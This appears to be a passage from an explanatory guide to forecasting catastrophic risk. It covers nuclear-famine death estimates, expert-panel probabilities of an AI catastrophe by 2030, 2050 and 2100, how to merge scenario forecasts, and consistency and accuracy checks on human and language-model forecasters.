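| 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution | 2.28 | 29 million |
| Even chance that each is right | 4.2 | 54 million |
| Rutgers only | 8.27 | 107 million |

An expected loss needs the mean, as Grilo's own treatment of detonations shows, even if the geometric mean is, as Grilo argued, the best estimate of the median of a lognormal distribution. Grilo considered the third row and rejected it because the mean depends heavily on which percentiles the two results represent. If they were the 25th and 75th, the mean would be 16 times as high as the Rutgers figure, which is absurd. This is a good reason not to fit a lognormal distribution to two points, but it doesn't justify using the median.

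Giving each model an even chance avoids the problem, because the average can't exceed the higher estimate. It also fits the dispute better. Commenting on a similar model by CEARCH, Hinge argued that blending the two results makes little sense when the groups disagree about whether firestorms will form and lift soot, and that the analyst should instead estimate how likely that is and weight the outcomes by that probability. Stan Pinsent, who built the CEARCH model, agreed that the firestorm question was the main distinction but had found no fair way to turn the evidence into weights.

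The geometric mean of 0.121 and 8.27 is about 1. A weighted average gives the same multiplier only if the Rutgers result has a weight of 11%, which is hard to defend given the findings about moisture. Even a weight of 25% would give 28 million deaths. An even split, which gives about 54 million, is a better starting point.

The multipliers are approximate, because deaths aren't proportional to soot in Grilo's model. With the Los Alamos figure, an average large war would produce 2.7 million tonnes of soot, and it would take about 8,800 detonations to reach the threshold for famine. Expected deaths would then be practically zero instead of 1.6 million, a change that barely affects the average. With the Rutgers figure, about 130 detonations would be enough. Roughly a quarter of the wars in the fitted distribution have between 130 and 1,070 detonations. The 107 million includes no famine deaths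 from these wars, so it is probably too low, and so is the 54 million average.

Whether famine would kill more people than the bombs also depends on the soot figure. Grilo guessed that a large war would kill 337 million people directly, so the 392 million famine deaths are 1.16 times as many. The ratio would be 0.14 with the Los Alamos figure and 9.6 with the Rutgers figure. The total expected deaths from nuclear war would also include direct deaths, even those from wars too small to cause a famine.

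### Why other estimates differ

In 2019, Luisa Rodriguez modelled the famine that would follow a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Grilo updated the world population in the model and got an average of 6.69 billion deaths. Rodriguez's yearly probability of such a war, 0.38%, compounds to 9.42% over 26 years. Multiplying that probability by the average death toll gives 630 million expected deaths, 49 times Grilo's own estimate of expected deaths.

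| | Rodriguez | Grilo | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war before 2050 | 9.42% (US–Russia) | 32% (any countries) | 0.29 |
| War becomes large | treated as certain | 10.3% | 9.7 |
| Share of people who starve | 75.5% | 4.43% | 17 |

The second row pairs the probability of a nuclear war of any size with the deaths from a huge one. The 0.38% is the probability of at least one detonation, as Rodriguez confirmed to Grilo, but the severity model assumes a first strike with about 1,300 American or 1,100 Russian weapons, followed by a similar retaliation. If only 10.3% of these wars became that large, the 630 million would fall to 65 million. The right correction is probably smaller, since a war between the two largest nuclear powers is more likely to escalate than most.

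The difference in soot explains only a small part of the gap in the third row. Rodriguez expected 31 million tonnes, which on Grilo's curve would starve about 11% of people, or 2.5 times as many as Grilo's 22.1 million tonnes. The remaining factor of almost 7 comes from different assumptions about what happens to the food supply. Rodriguez's death rates look too high. Xia and colleagues, whose work is on the more pessimistic side of the dispute, later estimated that 27 to 37 million tonnes would leave 1.4 to 2.1 billion people without food even with no adaptation. Rodriguez also warned that the estimate assumed the nuclear winter research was correct, and that doubts about it could substantially reduce the expected harm.

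An earlier revision of Rodriguez's model shows how sensitive the probability of extreme outcomes is to the model's formulas and assumptions. Rodriguez corrected three typing errors in the formulas and allowed for several bombs on each large city, among other changes, which raised the expected soot from 20 to 30 million tonnes. The probability of more than 50 million tonnes, the level at which researchers expected a catastrophic winter, rose from just under 1% to about 11%.

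Hinge's estimate is closer to Grilo's than it first appears. For a full-scale war between Russia and NATO with extensive attacks on cities, Hinge expected 20 to 50 million tonnes of soot, 2–6°C of cooling, and many more deaths from starvation than from the weapons. Hinge gave no expected number of famine deaths, but extending Grilo's curve in a straight line gives between 250 million and 2.3 billion for that range of soot. Grilo's 22.1 million tonnes is near the bottom of the range, mainly because Hinge gives the Los Alamos result little weight.

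CEARCH's model gives a lower estimate than Grilo's, at 75,000 deaths a year. Most of the difference comes from the probability of war. Pinsent put the chance of a war with at least 100 detonations involving the United States, Russia or China at 0.099% a year, or 2.5% over 26 years. Grilo's inputs imply 0.32 × 0.39 = 12.5% for a war of that size between any countries.

Pinsent also tested which assumption most affects the estimated cooling. In the original model, a quarter of wars with at least 100 detonations cause more than 0.66°C of cooling. When Pinsent counted only wars with at least 1,000 detonations, the figure rose to 1.24°C. When he instead assumed that soot would be between 10% and 100% of the Rutgers estimate, it rose to 3°C.

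### The estimate with newer forecasts

By late 2025, the Metaculus forecast for *Will a nuclear weapon be detonated as an act of war* (2020) had fallen from 32% to 25%. If the yearly risk were constant, two years without a detonation would lower the forecast to about 30%, because less time remains. The other five points reflect a change of opinion or of forecasters.

For escalation, Metaculus' *Number of Nuclear Detonations by 2050* (2021) showed 39% for over 100 detonations, as in 2023, and 10% for over 1,000, down from 11%. Lowering Grilo's 10.3% in the same proportion gives 9.4%. If the severity model stays the same, the new estimate is

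0.25 × 0.094 × 392,000,000 = 9.2 million,

or about 380,000 a year over the 24 years that remained.

This fall of almost 30% is not very reliable, because a few users can offset a change of seven percentage points on the main question by revising their forecasts for over 1,000 detonations. In January 2025, when 44 people had answered the escalation question, the Metaculus forecast for over 1,000 detonations was 14%. Combined with the same 25%, that gives 12.8 million deaths, almost exactly the original result.

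The choice between the median and the mean matters about as much. Earlier, when the main question had 441 forecasters, Metaculus showed a median of 20% and a mean of 28.8%. Using the mean would raise the expected deaths by 44%.

The arsenal forecast has risen since Grilo used 9,220 warheads for 2052. The page for a question by Stevens (2021) lists a forecast of 10,400 warheads in 2050, with a range of about 7,000 to 17,400, from only 17 forecasters. A larger arsenal hardly changes the chance of 1,070 detonations, because the Metaculus thresholds are numbers of weapons, not shares of the arsenal. It does allow larger wars at the top of the distribution.

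The direct question about the number of detonations still has a low median. Metaculus' *How many nuclear weapons will be detonated offensively by 2050* (2021) showed 14.9, compared with 35 for Grilo's fitted curve. An analyst who used 14.9 as the size of the war would again calculate no famine deaths.

With both forecasts updated and the two soot models weighted equally, the expected number of famine deaths before 2050 is about 39 million. The Los Alamos figure alone would give 1.1 million and the Rutgers figure alone 76 million, so better evidence about soot would change the estimate far more than two years of new forecasts did.

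## Worked estimate: an AI catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100

Grilo could model a nuclear war step by step, from detonations to soot to harvests to deaths. Nobody has a comparable model for an AI catastrophe, so an analyst has to start from people's direct judgements of how likely it is.

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, estimated the probability that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert's estimates were 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid. The analyst has to merge the two scenarios to get one probability for each date, and also has to estimate expected deaths without a severity model.

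### The panel and its question

At its launch in 2025, the panel had 119 AI policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists, according to *Introducing LEAP*. Twenty of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Sixty superforecasters answer the same questions.

The event is a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the same threshold as in the XPT. Only people alive at the start of the five years count, so births don't offset deaths. A Greek report of a Bloomberg article, insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, lists some of the routes panellists had in mind, including engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons and a nuclear conflict that AI escalates. Adding this estimate to a separate one for nuclear war will therefore count some wars twice.

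The scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030, whether or not people use it. An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a human professional and costs no more. Murphy and colleagues give the full descriptions, which include the following.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | half of those that take a person 8 hours | almost all that take up to 5 days | no human does better |
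| Research | breakthroughs come almost entirely from humans | rapid improvements, but no revolutions | years of work in days, weeks or months |
| Household robots | unload a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | do it in any American home, as fast as most people | also fix the plumbing, in any home in the world |

The Forecasting Research Institute's post on the results gives the dates for the catastrophe question only as "by 2030", "by 2050" and "by 2100". These most naturally mean the end of each year, because the scenarios run to the end of 2030 and the survey's question on smaller disasters runs to the end of 2050. The first horizon is then about four and a half years. If "by 2030" meant the start of 2030, the horizon would be about three and a half years, and the same 1% probability would imply a yearly risk almost 30% higher.

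### The yearly risk

The formula for two dates turns the cumulative forecasts into a yearly risk for each interval.

| Period | Slow, cumulative | Slow, per year | Rapid, cumulative | Rapid, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.08% | 0.02% | 1% | 0.22% |
| 2031–2050 | 1% | 0.05% | 5% | 0.21% |
| 2051–2100 | 2% | 0.02% | 10% | 0.11% |

Under rapid progress, for example, the risk from 2031 to 2050 is 1 − 0.95/0.99, or 4.04%, which is 0.21% a year over twenty years.

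Suppose the panel had answered only for 2030, and an analyst had assumed the same annual risk until the end of the century, 74.5 years after the survey. The estimate for rapid progress would be 1 − 0.99^(74.5/4.5), or 15%, compared with the panel's median of 10%. The estimate for slow progress would be 1.3%, compared with a median of 2%. No single correction would have fixed both estimates, because the first is too high and the second too low.

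The pattern makes sense if slow progress up to 2030 only postpones the danger. In a survey a few weeks earlier, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If the panel does agree, the median date for that was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening by 2039. Even if progress is slow until 2030, very capable AI could therefore still arrive in the following decades, when the yearly risk in the slow column is highest.

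After 2050 the rate falls in both scenarios. People may expect better defences by then, or may reason that a world that has survived twenty years of powerful AI is probably one of the safer ones.

### Merging the scenarios

Let s, m and r be the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress, and S, M and R the risks of catastrophe in each case. By the law of total probability, the overall risk is

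P = sS + mM + rR.

This works if every future belongs to exactly one scenario, including those in which the catastrophe comes first. If a disaster in 2028 stopped AI development, the panel might look back in 2030 and choose "slow", so the deaths would count under the slow scenario.

The institute's post gives S and R, but not M or the three weights. The panel's first survey gave 23% for rapid progress, but we can't use that as r because it was a predicted share of votes.

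Another survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), does have weights. It put the same scenarios to economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, the economists gave 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid. The superforecasters gave 45.0%, 42.4% and 12.6%. Individual forecasts varied widely. Among the AI experts, a quarter gave slow progress 16.5% or less and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

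M is still unknown, but it should lie between S and R. If moderate progress is only as dangerous as slow progress, the economists' weights give a probability of catastrophe by 2100 of 2% + 0.14 × 8% = 3.1%. If it is as dangerous as rapid progress, the probability is 2% + 0.614 × 8% = 6.9%.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged, M as low as S | 0.21% | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| Merged, M as high as R | 0.64% | 3.5% | 6.9% |
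| Experts' direct forecast | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

LEAP's experts also estimated the risk without any assumption about AI progress. The last row shows their median answers, as reported by insider.gr, as a check on the merged range. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) repeats the 2030 and 2050 figures. All three medians fall inside the merged range, which is reassuring because the weights came from different people.

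With a direct forecast D, we can solve for the missing figure:

M = (D − sS − rR)/m.

For 2100 this is (5% − 0.77% − 1.4%)/0.474, or 6.0%. The same calculation gives 0.27% for 2030 and 1.9% for 2050. These values are rough. If LEAP's experts gave rapid progress 20% instead of 14%, and moderate progress six points less, M would fall to 0.17% for 2030, 1.5% for 2050 and 5.4% for 2100.

The direct forecast also limits the probability that the panel could have given to rapid progress. Someone who holds the median views for 2030, and thinks moderate progress is at least as dangerous as slow progress, can give rapid progress a probability of at most (0.3 − 0.08)/(1 − 0.08), or 24%. Any higher probability would put the total risk above 0.3%. An analyst who now thinks rapid progress is more likely than 24% would need to adjust the direct forecasts before using them.

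### The weight on rapid progress

The slow scenario, in which AI rarely solves difficult problems in a new way, has become hard to defend as a description of 2030. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, was proved with AI in November 2026. In LEAP's 2025 survey, the median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2040.

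On the blog Bayesian Investor, a superforecaster reports having given slow progress only 3% as early as February 2026, with 48% for moderate and 49% for rapid. That was the highest figure for rapid progress among the superforecasters in the economics survey. If we set the slow scenario's weight to zero, the overall risk depends only on r:

P = M + r(R − M).

| Weight on rapid progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
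|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.27% | 1.9% | 6.0% |
| 25% | 0.45% | 2.7% | 7.0% |
| 50% | 0.64% | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| 75% | 0.82% | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| 100% | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Leaving 5% on slow progress, taken from moderate, would lower the figures for 2100 by only 0.2 percentage points.

Most of the evidence since the economics survey points to a weight higher than 14%. In April and May 2026, the median forecast among LEAP's experts was that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert up to 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported a model that managed 3.1 hours. In 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports a score of 97.6% on the hardest tier.

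AI also seems to be speeding up its own development. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI. They measured progress by scores on well-specified tests, which may exaggerate progress on messier work. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary, although one of its founders agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research.

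Several forecasters then moved their predictions forward by years. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agreed with the direction but worried that some were going too far. Zvi put the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warned that when progress is exponential, small differences in how fast it accelerates can shift the dates a lot. Zvi also noted that companies or governments might agree to slow down.

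Physical tasks are the best reason not to go close to 100%. In the rapid scenario, robots do housework and repairs better than most people, but the best AI in Artificial Analysis's test often failed to control even a simulated robot. The scenario's driverless cars are 99.9% safer than human drivers and can drive off-road. Waymo's cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026), and they don't drive everywhere.

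However, panellists choose the scenario that matches best, so they could choose rapid progress even if robots can't do plumbing. If AI does years of research in weeks by 2030 but robots remain clumsy, either moderate or rapid would be a reasonable choice.

A weight of about 50% seems defensible, though anything from 30% to 75% is hard to rule out. At 50%, the risk is 0.64% by 2030, 3.5% by 2050 and 8% by 2100. The 2030 figure is about twice the experts' direct forecast, and the 2100 figure is 1.6 times their forecast. An analyst who doesn't trust the derived values of M can still say that the risk by 2100 is between 6% and 10%.

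The table changes the weight but keeps the risk within each scenario fixed, which may be wrong. The experts who gave 1% by 2030 may have imagined rapid progress arriving near the end of the period. If it arrives in 2027, the world will spend three more years exposed to it before 2031 and have less time to prepare. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel wrote that fast progress is dangerous partly because it leaves less time to adapt. The next survey should ask again for the risk within each scenario as well as the weights.

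XPT participants made a similar adjustment in 2022, when a follow-up survey asked them to assume AGI by 2070. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. (The follow-up asked about extinction from any cause, so part of the rise may have nothing to do with AI.)

### Medians from different questions

For rapid progress, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause. The median share of the total risk that experts attributed to AI was 67%. An example with three invented forecasters shows that this third figure doesn't follow from the first two, even though 10/15 is also 67%.

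| Forecaster | AI | Any cause | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| C | 12% | 15% | 80% |
| Median | 10% | 15% | 25% |

The first two medians are the same as LEAP's, but the median share is 25%. Subtracting the medians doesn't work either, because 15% minus 10% is five percentage points, while the forecasters' own differences are 9, 30 and 3 points, with a median of 9. Each median can come from a different forecaster, so sums and ratios that hold for each person's forecasts may not hold for the medians.

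The institute avoided this mistake by calculating the share for each respondent and then taking the median, so the 67% soundly describes the middle expert's opinion. It would be a mistake, however, to calculate the total risk by dividing the median risk from AI by the median share. In the slow scenario, the median risk from AI was 2% and the median share was roughly 30%, but that doesn't make the total risk 6.7% (2%/0.30).

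The values of M above have the same weakness, because they come from medians of separate questions and averages from another survey. Even if every expert's forecasts were consistent, the weighted medians might not equal the median direct forecast. For questions whose answers must add up to 100%, such as the scenarios, Murphy and colleagues report averages instead of medians, because averages preserve that total.

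An analyst who had the individual answers could merge the scenarios for each expert and then take the mean of the results. This mean would probably be higher than the median, and higher still if the experts who think rapid progress is likely also think it is especially dangerous.

### From thresholds to deaths

A forecast of the probability that more than 10% of humanity will die only sets lower and upper limits on the expected number of deaths, because such a catastrophe could kill anywhere from a tenth of humanity to all of it. If the probability is 8%, the expected share killed is between 0.8% and 8%. For a population of 8 billion, that is between 64 million and 640 million deaths.

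Forecasts for a higher threshold narrow the range. The XPT asked about both a catastrophe and extinction. By 2100, the superforecasters' medians were 2.13% for an AI catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction by AI. That leaves 1.75% for catastrophes short of extinction. If those kill only a tenth of humanity, the expected share killed is

0.10 × 1.75% + 0.38% = 0.56%.

If they kill almost everyone, it is 2.13%. The 2022 medians give the following ranges.

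| XPT group | Date | Over 10% dead | Extinction | Expected share killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0.001–0.01% |
| Superforecasters | 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 0.10–0.73% |
| Superforecasters | 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 0.56–2.13% |
| AI experts | 2030 | 0.35% | 0.02% | 0.05–0.35% |
| AI experts | 2050 | 5% | 1.1% | 1.5–5% |
| AI experts | 2100 | 12% | 3% | 3.9–12% |

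For a population of 8 billion, the ranges for expected deaths by 2100 are 44 to 170 million for the superforecasters and 310 to 960 million for the experts. The ranges don't overlap, so a severity model couldn't make the groups' estimates agree without changing their probabilities.

Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions. The five who were best at predicting other participants' answers had medians of 3% for a catastrophe and 0.24% for extinction. That gives a range of 0.5% to 3%, which is much closer to the superforecasters' estimates. Five people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but their answers show how much the experts' result depends on who is in the group.

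By 2026 some forecasts had risen and others had fallen. LEAP's superforecasters gave 0.1% by 2030, 0.88% by 2050 and 2.4% by 2100 when asked directly. Their figure for 2030 was ten times the XPT's, although almost half of the XPT's forecast period to 2030 had passed, while the figure for 2100 had hardly changed. LEAP's experts gave 5% by 2100, well below the 12% given by the XPT's experts. The two projects recruited different experts, so the lower figure isn't evidence that experts became less worried.

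An analyst can narrow the range for LEAP by applying the XPT's ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk by 2100, which was 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. With a catastrophe risk of 8%, the lower ratio gives a 1.4% chance of extinction. The expected share of people killed is then at least 2.1%, which raises the minimum expected deaths from 64 million to about 170 million. This assumes that the ratio hasn't changed since 2022 and that it also applies to LEAP's panel.

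Adding an intermediate threshold would narrow the range more than adding another decimal place to the existing forecasts. Suppose the XPT superforecasters had also given a 1% chance that AI kills over half of humanity by 2100. The minimum would rise to 0.38% + 0.5 × 0.62% + 0.1 × 1.13% = 0.80%, and the maximum would fall to 1% + 0.5 × 1.13% = 1.57%, cutting the width of the range by about half.

The method fails when thresholds are far apart. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 2% chance of a catastrophe. The remaining 60% covers everything from a costly failure that kills nobody to a disaster that kills just under a tenth of humanity. It could therefore add anywhere from zero to 480 million expected deaths, and the upper end is three times the most that catastrophes could add.

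AIRO, the institute's dashboard of AI forecasts, could fill some of this gap. Harford says its questions range from AI killing a thousand people to AI killing a tenth of the world's population.

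## Testing the estimate and deciding how far to trust it

With a 50% weight on rapid progress, the AI estimate came to 0.64% by 2030, 3.5% by 2050 and 8% by 2100. Before using figures like these, an analyst can check them for contradictions and find out which input affects them most, without new evidence. The accuracy of such forecasts is harder to judge, because most of the evidence covers horizons of a few years.

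### Looking for contradictions

A cumulative probability can't fall as the horizon grows, which is easiest to check by working out the yearly risk in each interval. For the AI estimate it is 0.14% until the end of 2030, 0.15% from 2031 to 2050 and 0.10% after that, which is believable. If the analyst replaces the 2030 figure with 4% from another source, the formula for two dates gives a risk of 1 − 0.965/0.96, or −0.5%, for 2031 to 2050, which is impossible. A replacement of 3.4% would pass the test, but the yearly risk would drop from 0.77% to 0.005% on 1 January 2031, which suggests that the two sources disagree about the risk itself.

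The same rule applies to severity. The probability can't rise as the threshold gets stricter.

The parts must also agree with the total. If a catastrophe has several possible causes, its probability must be at least that of the most likely cause and at most the sum of the probabilities of all the causes. If three causes have probabilities of 2%, 3% and 4%, the total must lie between 4% and 9%, and it is 8.7% if the causes are independent. Similarly, a forecast without conditions must lie between the lowest and the highest forecast for the scenarios it covers. The direct forecasts of LEAP's experts pass this test for all three dates.

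Testing each person's answers separately is best, because medians can break the rule about sums even when every forecaster is consistent. The rule about horizons doesn't have this problem, because if no forecaster gives a lower probability for 2050 than for 2030, the median of the same group can't be lower for 2050 either.

The next test compares the chain with a direct answer. Suppose an agency wants the expected deaths from a solar storm that strikes before the end of 2050 and cuts off a continent's electricity for months. It puts the chance of a large enough storm at 10%, the chance that such a storm causes the blackout at 20%, and the average death toll from the blackout at 5 million. The chance of the blackout is then 2%, and the expected loss is 100,000 deaths.

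Suppose the same forecasters answer 6% when asked directly for the chance of a blackout caused by a storm, while the chain gives 2%. If the chance of a storm stays at 10%, the chance of a blackout given a storm would have to be 60% instead of 20% for the chain to give 6%. The agency can ask the forecasters whether they believe the 60%. If they don't, they should lower their direct answer or explain what the chain left out. In Samotsvety's October estimate, a comparison like this would have shown that the gap came from two of the seven forecasters.

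### Finding the input that matters most

The agency now varies one input at a time over its plausible range and leaves the others at their central values.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Expected deaths | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm by 2050 | 6% | 10% | 15% | 60,000–150,000 | 2.5 |
| Blackout, given the storm | 2% | 20% | 50% | 10,000–250,000 | 25 |
| Average deaths | 2 million | 5 million | 12 million | 40,000–240,000 | 6 |

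The ranges should all have the same chance of containing the right value, such as 90%. Otherwise, the input whose expert was most cautious will look the most important.

Setting everything low gives 2,400 deaths and setting everything high gives 900,000, but all three inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme unless they are linked. If they are independent and roughly lognormal, the ratio between the ends of the combined range is

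exp(√(ln²2.5 + ln²25 + ln²6)) = about 45.

This formula also shows how useful further research would be. Learning the exact chance of a storm would reduce the ratio only from 45 to 40, while learning the exact chance of a blackout would reduce it to 7.5. The agency should therefore fund research on transformers rather than sunspots, although the storm is the more natural thing to forecast.

It also helps to find the value at which a decision would change. If a protection programme is worth its cost above 50,000 expected deaths, the blackout step needs a probability of at least 10% to justify the programme. Experts who can't agree whether that probability is 15% or 40% may all agree that it is above 10%.

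The table should also include choices of method, including the pooling rule and any guessed conversion between horizons. In Grilo's famine estimate, how the two soot models were averaged changed the result more than any new forecast did. Varying one input at a time can also miss the effect of combinations. If a loss begins only above a threshold, raising two inputs together may cross it even when raising either one alone does not.

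### Consistency checks on AI forecasters

AI forecasters can answer hundreds of related questions in separate sessions, which makes these tests easy to automate. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) started from ordinary questions and had a language model write related ones, such as a question about the opposite event, a stricter version or a conditional version. They then tested the forecasters' answers against ten rules of probability.

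Their main measure treats the forecasts as prices at which the forecaster must trade. The score is the profit that a clever bettor could guarantee, whatever happens. For a forecast F(x) and a forecast F(¬x) of the opposite event, it is

−2 ln(√(F(x)(1 − F(¬x))) + √((1 − F(x))F(¬x))).

A forecaster who gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite scores 0.01, which the researchers counted as the smallest failure. Answers of 89% and 1% are also ten points off a total of 100%, but they score 0.057 because the measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. This strictness suits rare catastrophes. A forecaster who gives a disaster 0.1% and its absence 98% is only about two points short of 100% but still fails, which is right because the shortfall is about twenty times the 0.1% forecast.

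OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of 2024, often gave inconsistent probabilities. On questions from Metaculus and a similar site, it failed 58% of the checks that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1, and 27% of the checks that a stricter event is no more likely than a broader one. It also failed 41% of the checks that P(A) × P(B|A) equals the probability of both A and B.

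The last of these checks, the multiplication rule, was also the most informative. Across the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, violations of the rule correlated at 0.92 with the Brier score on the platform questions, so models that broke the rule more tended to forecast worse. The correlation was 0.51 for the check on stricter events. On a second set of questions, written from news articles, it was 0.71 for the multiplication rule and slightly negative for the check on opposite events. Some of this correlation only reflects that better models do better on both measures, and the researchers tested few models.

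Consistency can't replace accuracy as a target. A forecaster who knows nothing can pass the check on opposite events by answering 50% to every question. When the researchers adjusted a model's answers to remove its contradictions, it became more consistent on the rules they had targeted but did not reliably improve on other rules or forecast more accurately. Improving accuracy may instead improve consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites work in which training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts also made it more consistent, although nobody had trained it for consistency.

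Newer models still make these mistakes. In an example from *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. Someone who asked only the second question would not have seen the inconsistency.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) describes a better repair. For each question, the system writes related questions and has a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 answer them all. A small model then reads the answers and the reasoning behind each, and revises the whole set. The table compares this method with simpler ones on questions from mid-2026. Negative numbers are improvements.

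| Method | Brier score | Violations between stricter and looser events |
|---|---|---|
| Revise after reading the reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average ten runs of the same question | −6.6% | −53% |
| Move to the nearest consistent numbers | −2.8% | −100% |
| Platt scaling | +1.7% | +5% |
| Ask a model without special training to reconcile the answers | +4.0% | −100% |

When the researchers withheld the reasoning from their system, its gain in accuracy shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. An analyst whose figures fail a test should go back to the reasons behind them, as the more accurate version of the system did. Scaling 60% and 50% down until they add up to 100% hides the mistake behind at least one of them.

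### Accuracy over longer horizons

A consistent set of forecasts can still be wrong, and forecasts usually get worse as the event gets further away. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. We can't infer from this how large their advantage would be 25 years ahead.

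*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts* (2024), by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, provides some of the few results at that range. They analysed judgements made in 1988 and 1997 about risks over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at forecasting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster as the horizon lengthened on subjects where specialists had no advantage at short range.

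An analyst can check whether specialists in a subject beat informed outsiders over five years. If they don't, their figure for 2100 deserves little extra weight. But the researchers also considered how the scores would have changed if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have grown if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war before then. Results from 25 years without a great shock are therefore weak evidence of who is good at forecasting one.

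The XPT lets us compare forecasters' short-range accuracy with their views on catastrophe. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, most of them about AI, energy and weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The tournament's most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, while a sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the tournament's median participant.

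Individual forecasters did not beat two very simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favours such rules. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to slightly beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. This supports pooling forecasts, but the evidence comes from questions where the past was a good guide, and a catastrophe would be a break with the past.

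The correlations between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their forecasts of long-range catastrophic risk were all close to zero. An analyst therefore can't use track records to choose between the experts' 6% and the superforecasters' 1% for extinction. With only 38 questions, many on related subjects, a weak correlation could also have gone unnoticed.

On AI alone, there was a difference. These are the average probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened.

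| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results aren't independent, because one mistake about the speed of AI would have produced all of them. If they amount to a single surprise, the ratio of the experts' figure to the superforecasters' is about 3, and an analyst who started with equal trust in both groups would move to about 75% trust in the experts on AI progress. If the results were independent, we could multiply each column, which would give a ratio of 65 and raise that trust to 98%. Both percentages apply only to how fast AI improves, and the experts could be right about that and wrong about whether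 AI kills people.

### What the misses on AI imply

LEAP's panellists have since had a larger surprise, over the Millennium Prize Problems. In August and September 2025, the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of helping to solve one by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). The middle half of the experts ranged from 30% to 81% for 2040. Doubters wrote that such problems need deep new concepts, and that the AI of the time could only apply known techniques.

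The first solution came within a year or so. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presented an AI system's proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 AI agents had worked on it. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude followed with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that two independent groups confirmed it the next day. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says superforecasters had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

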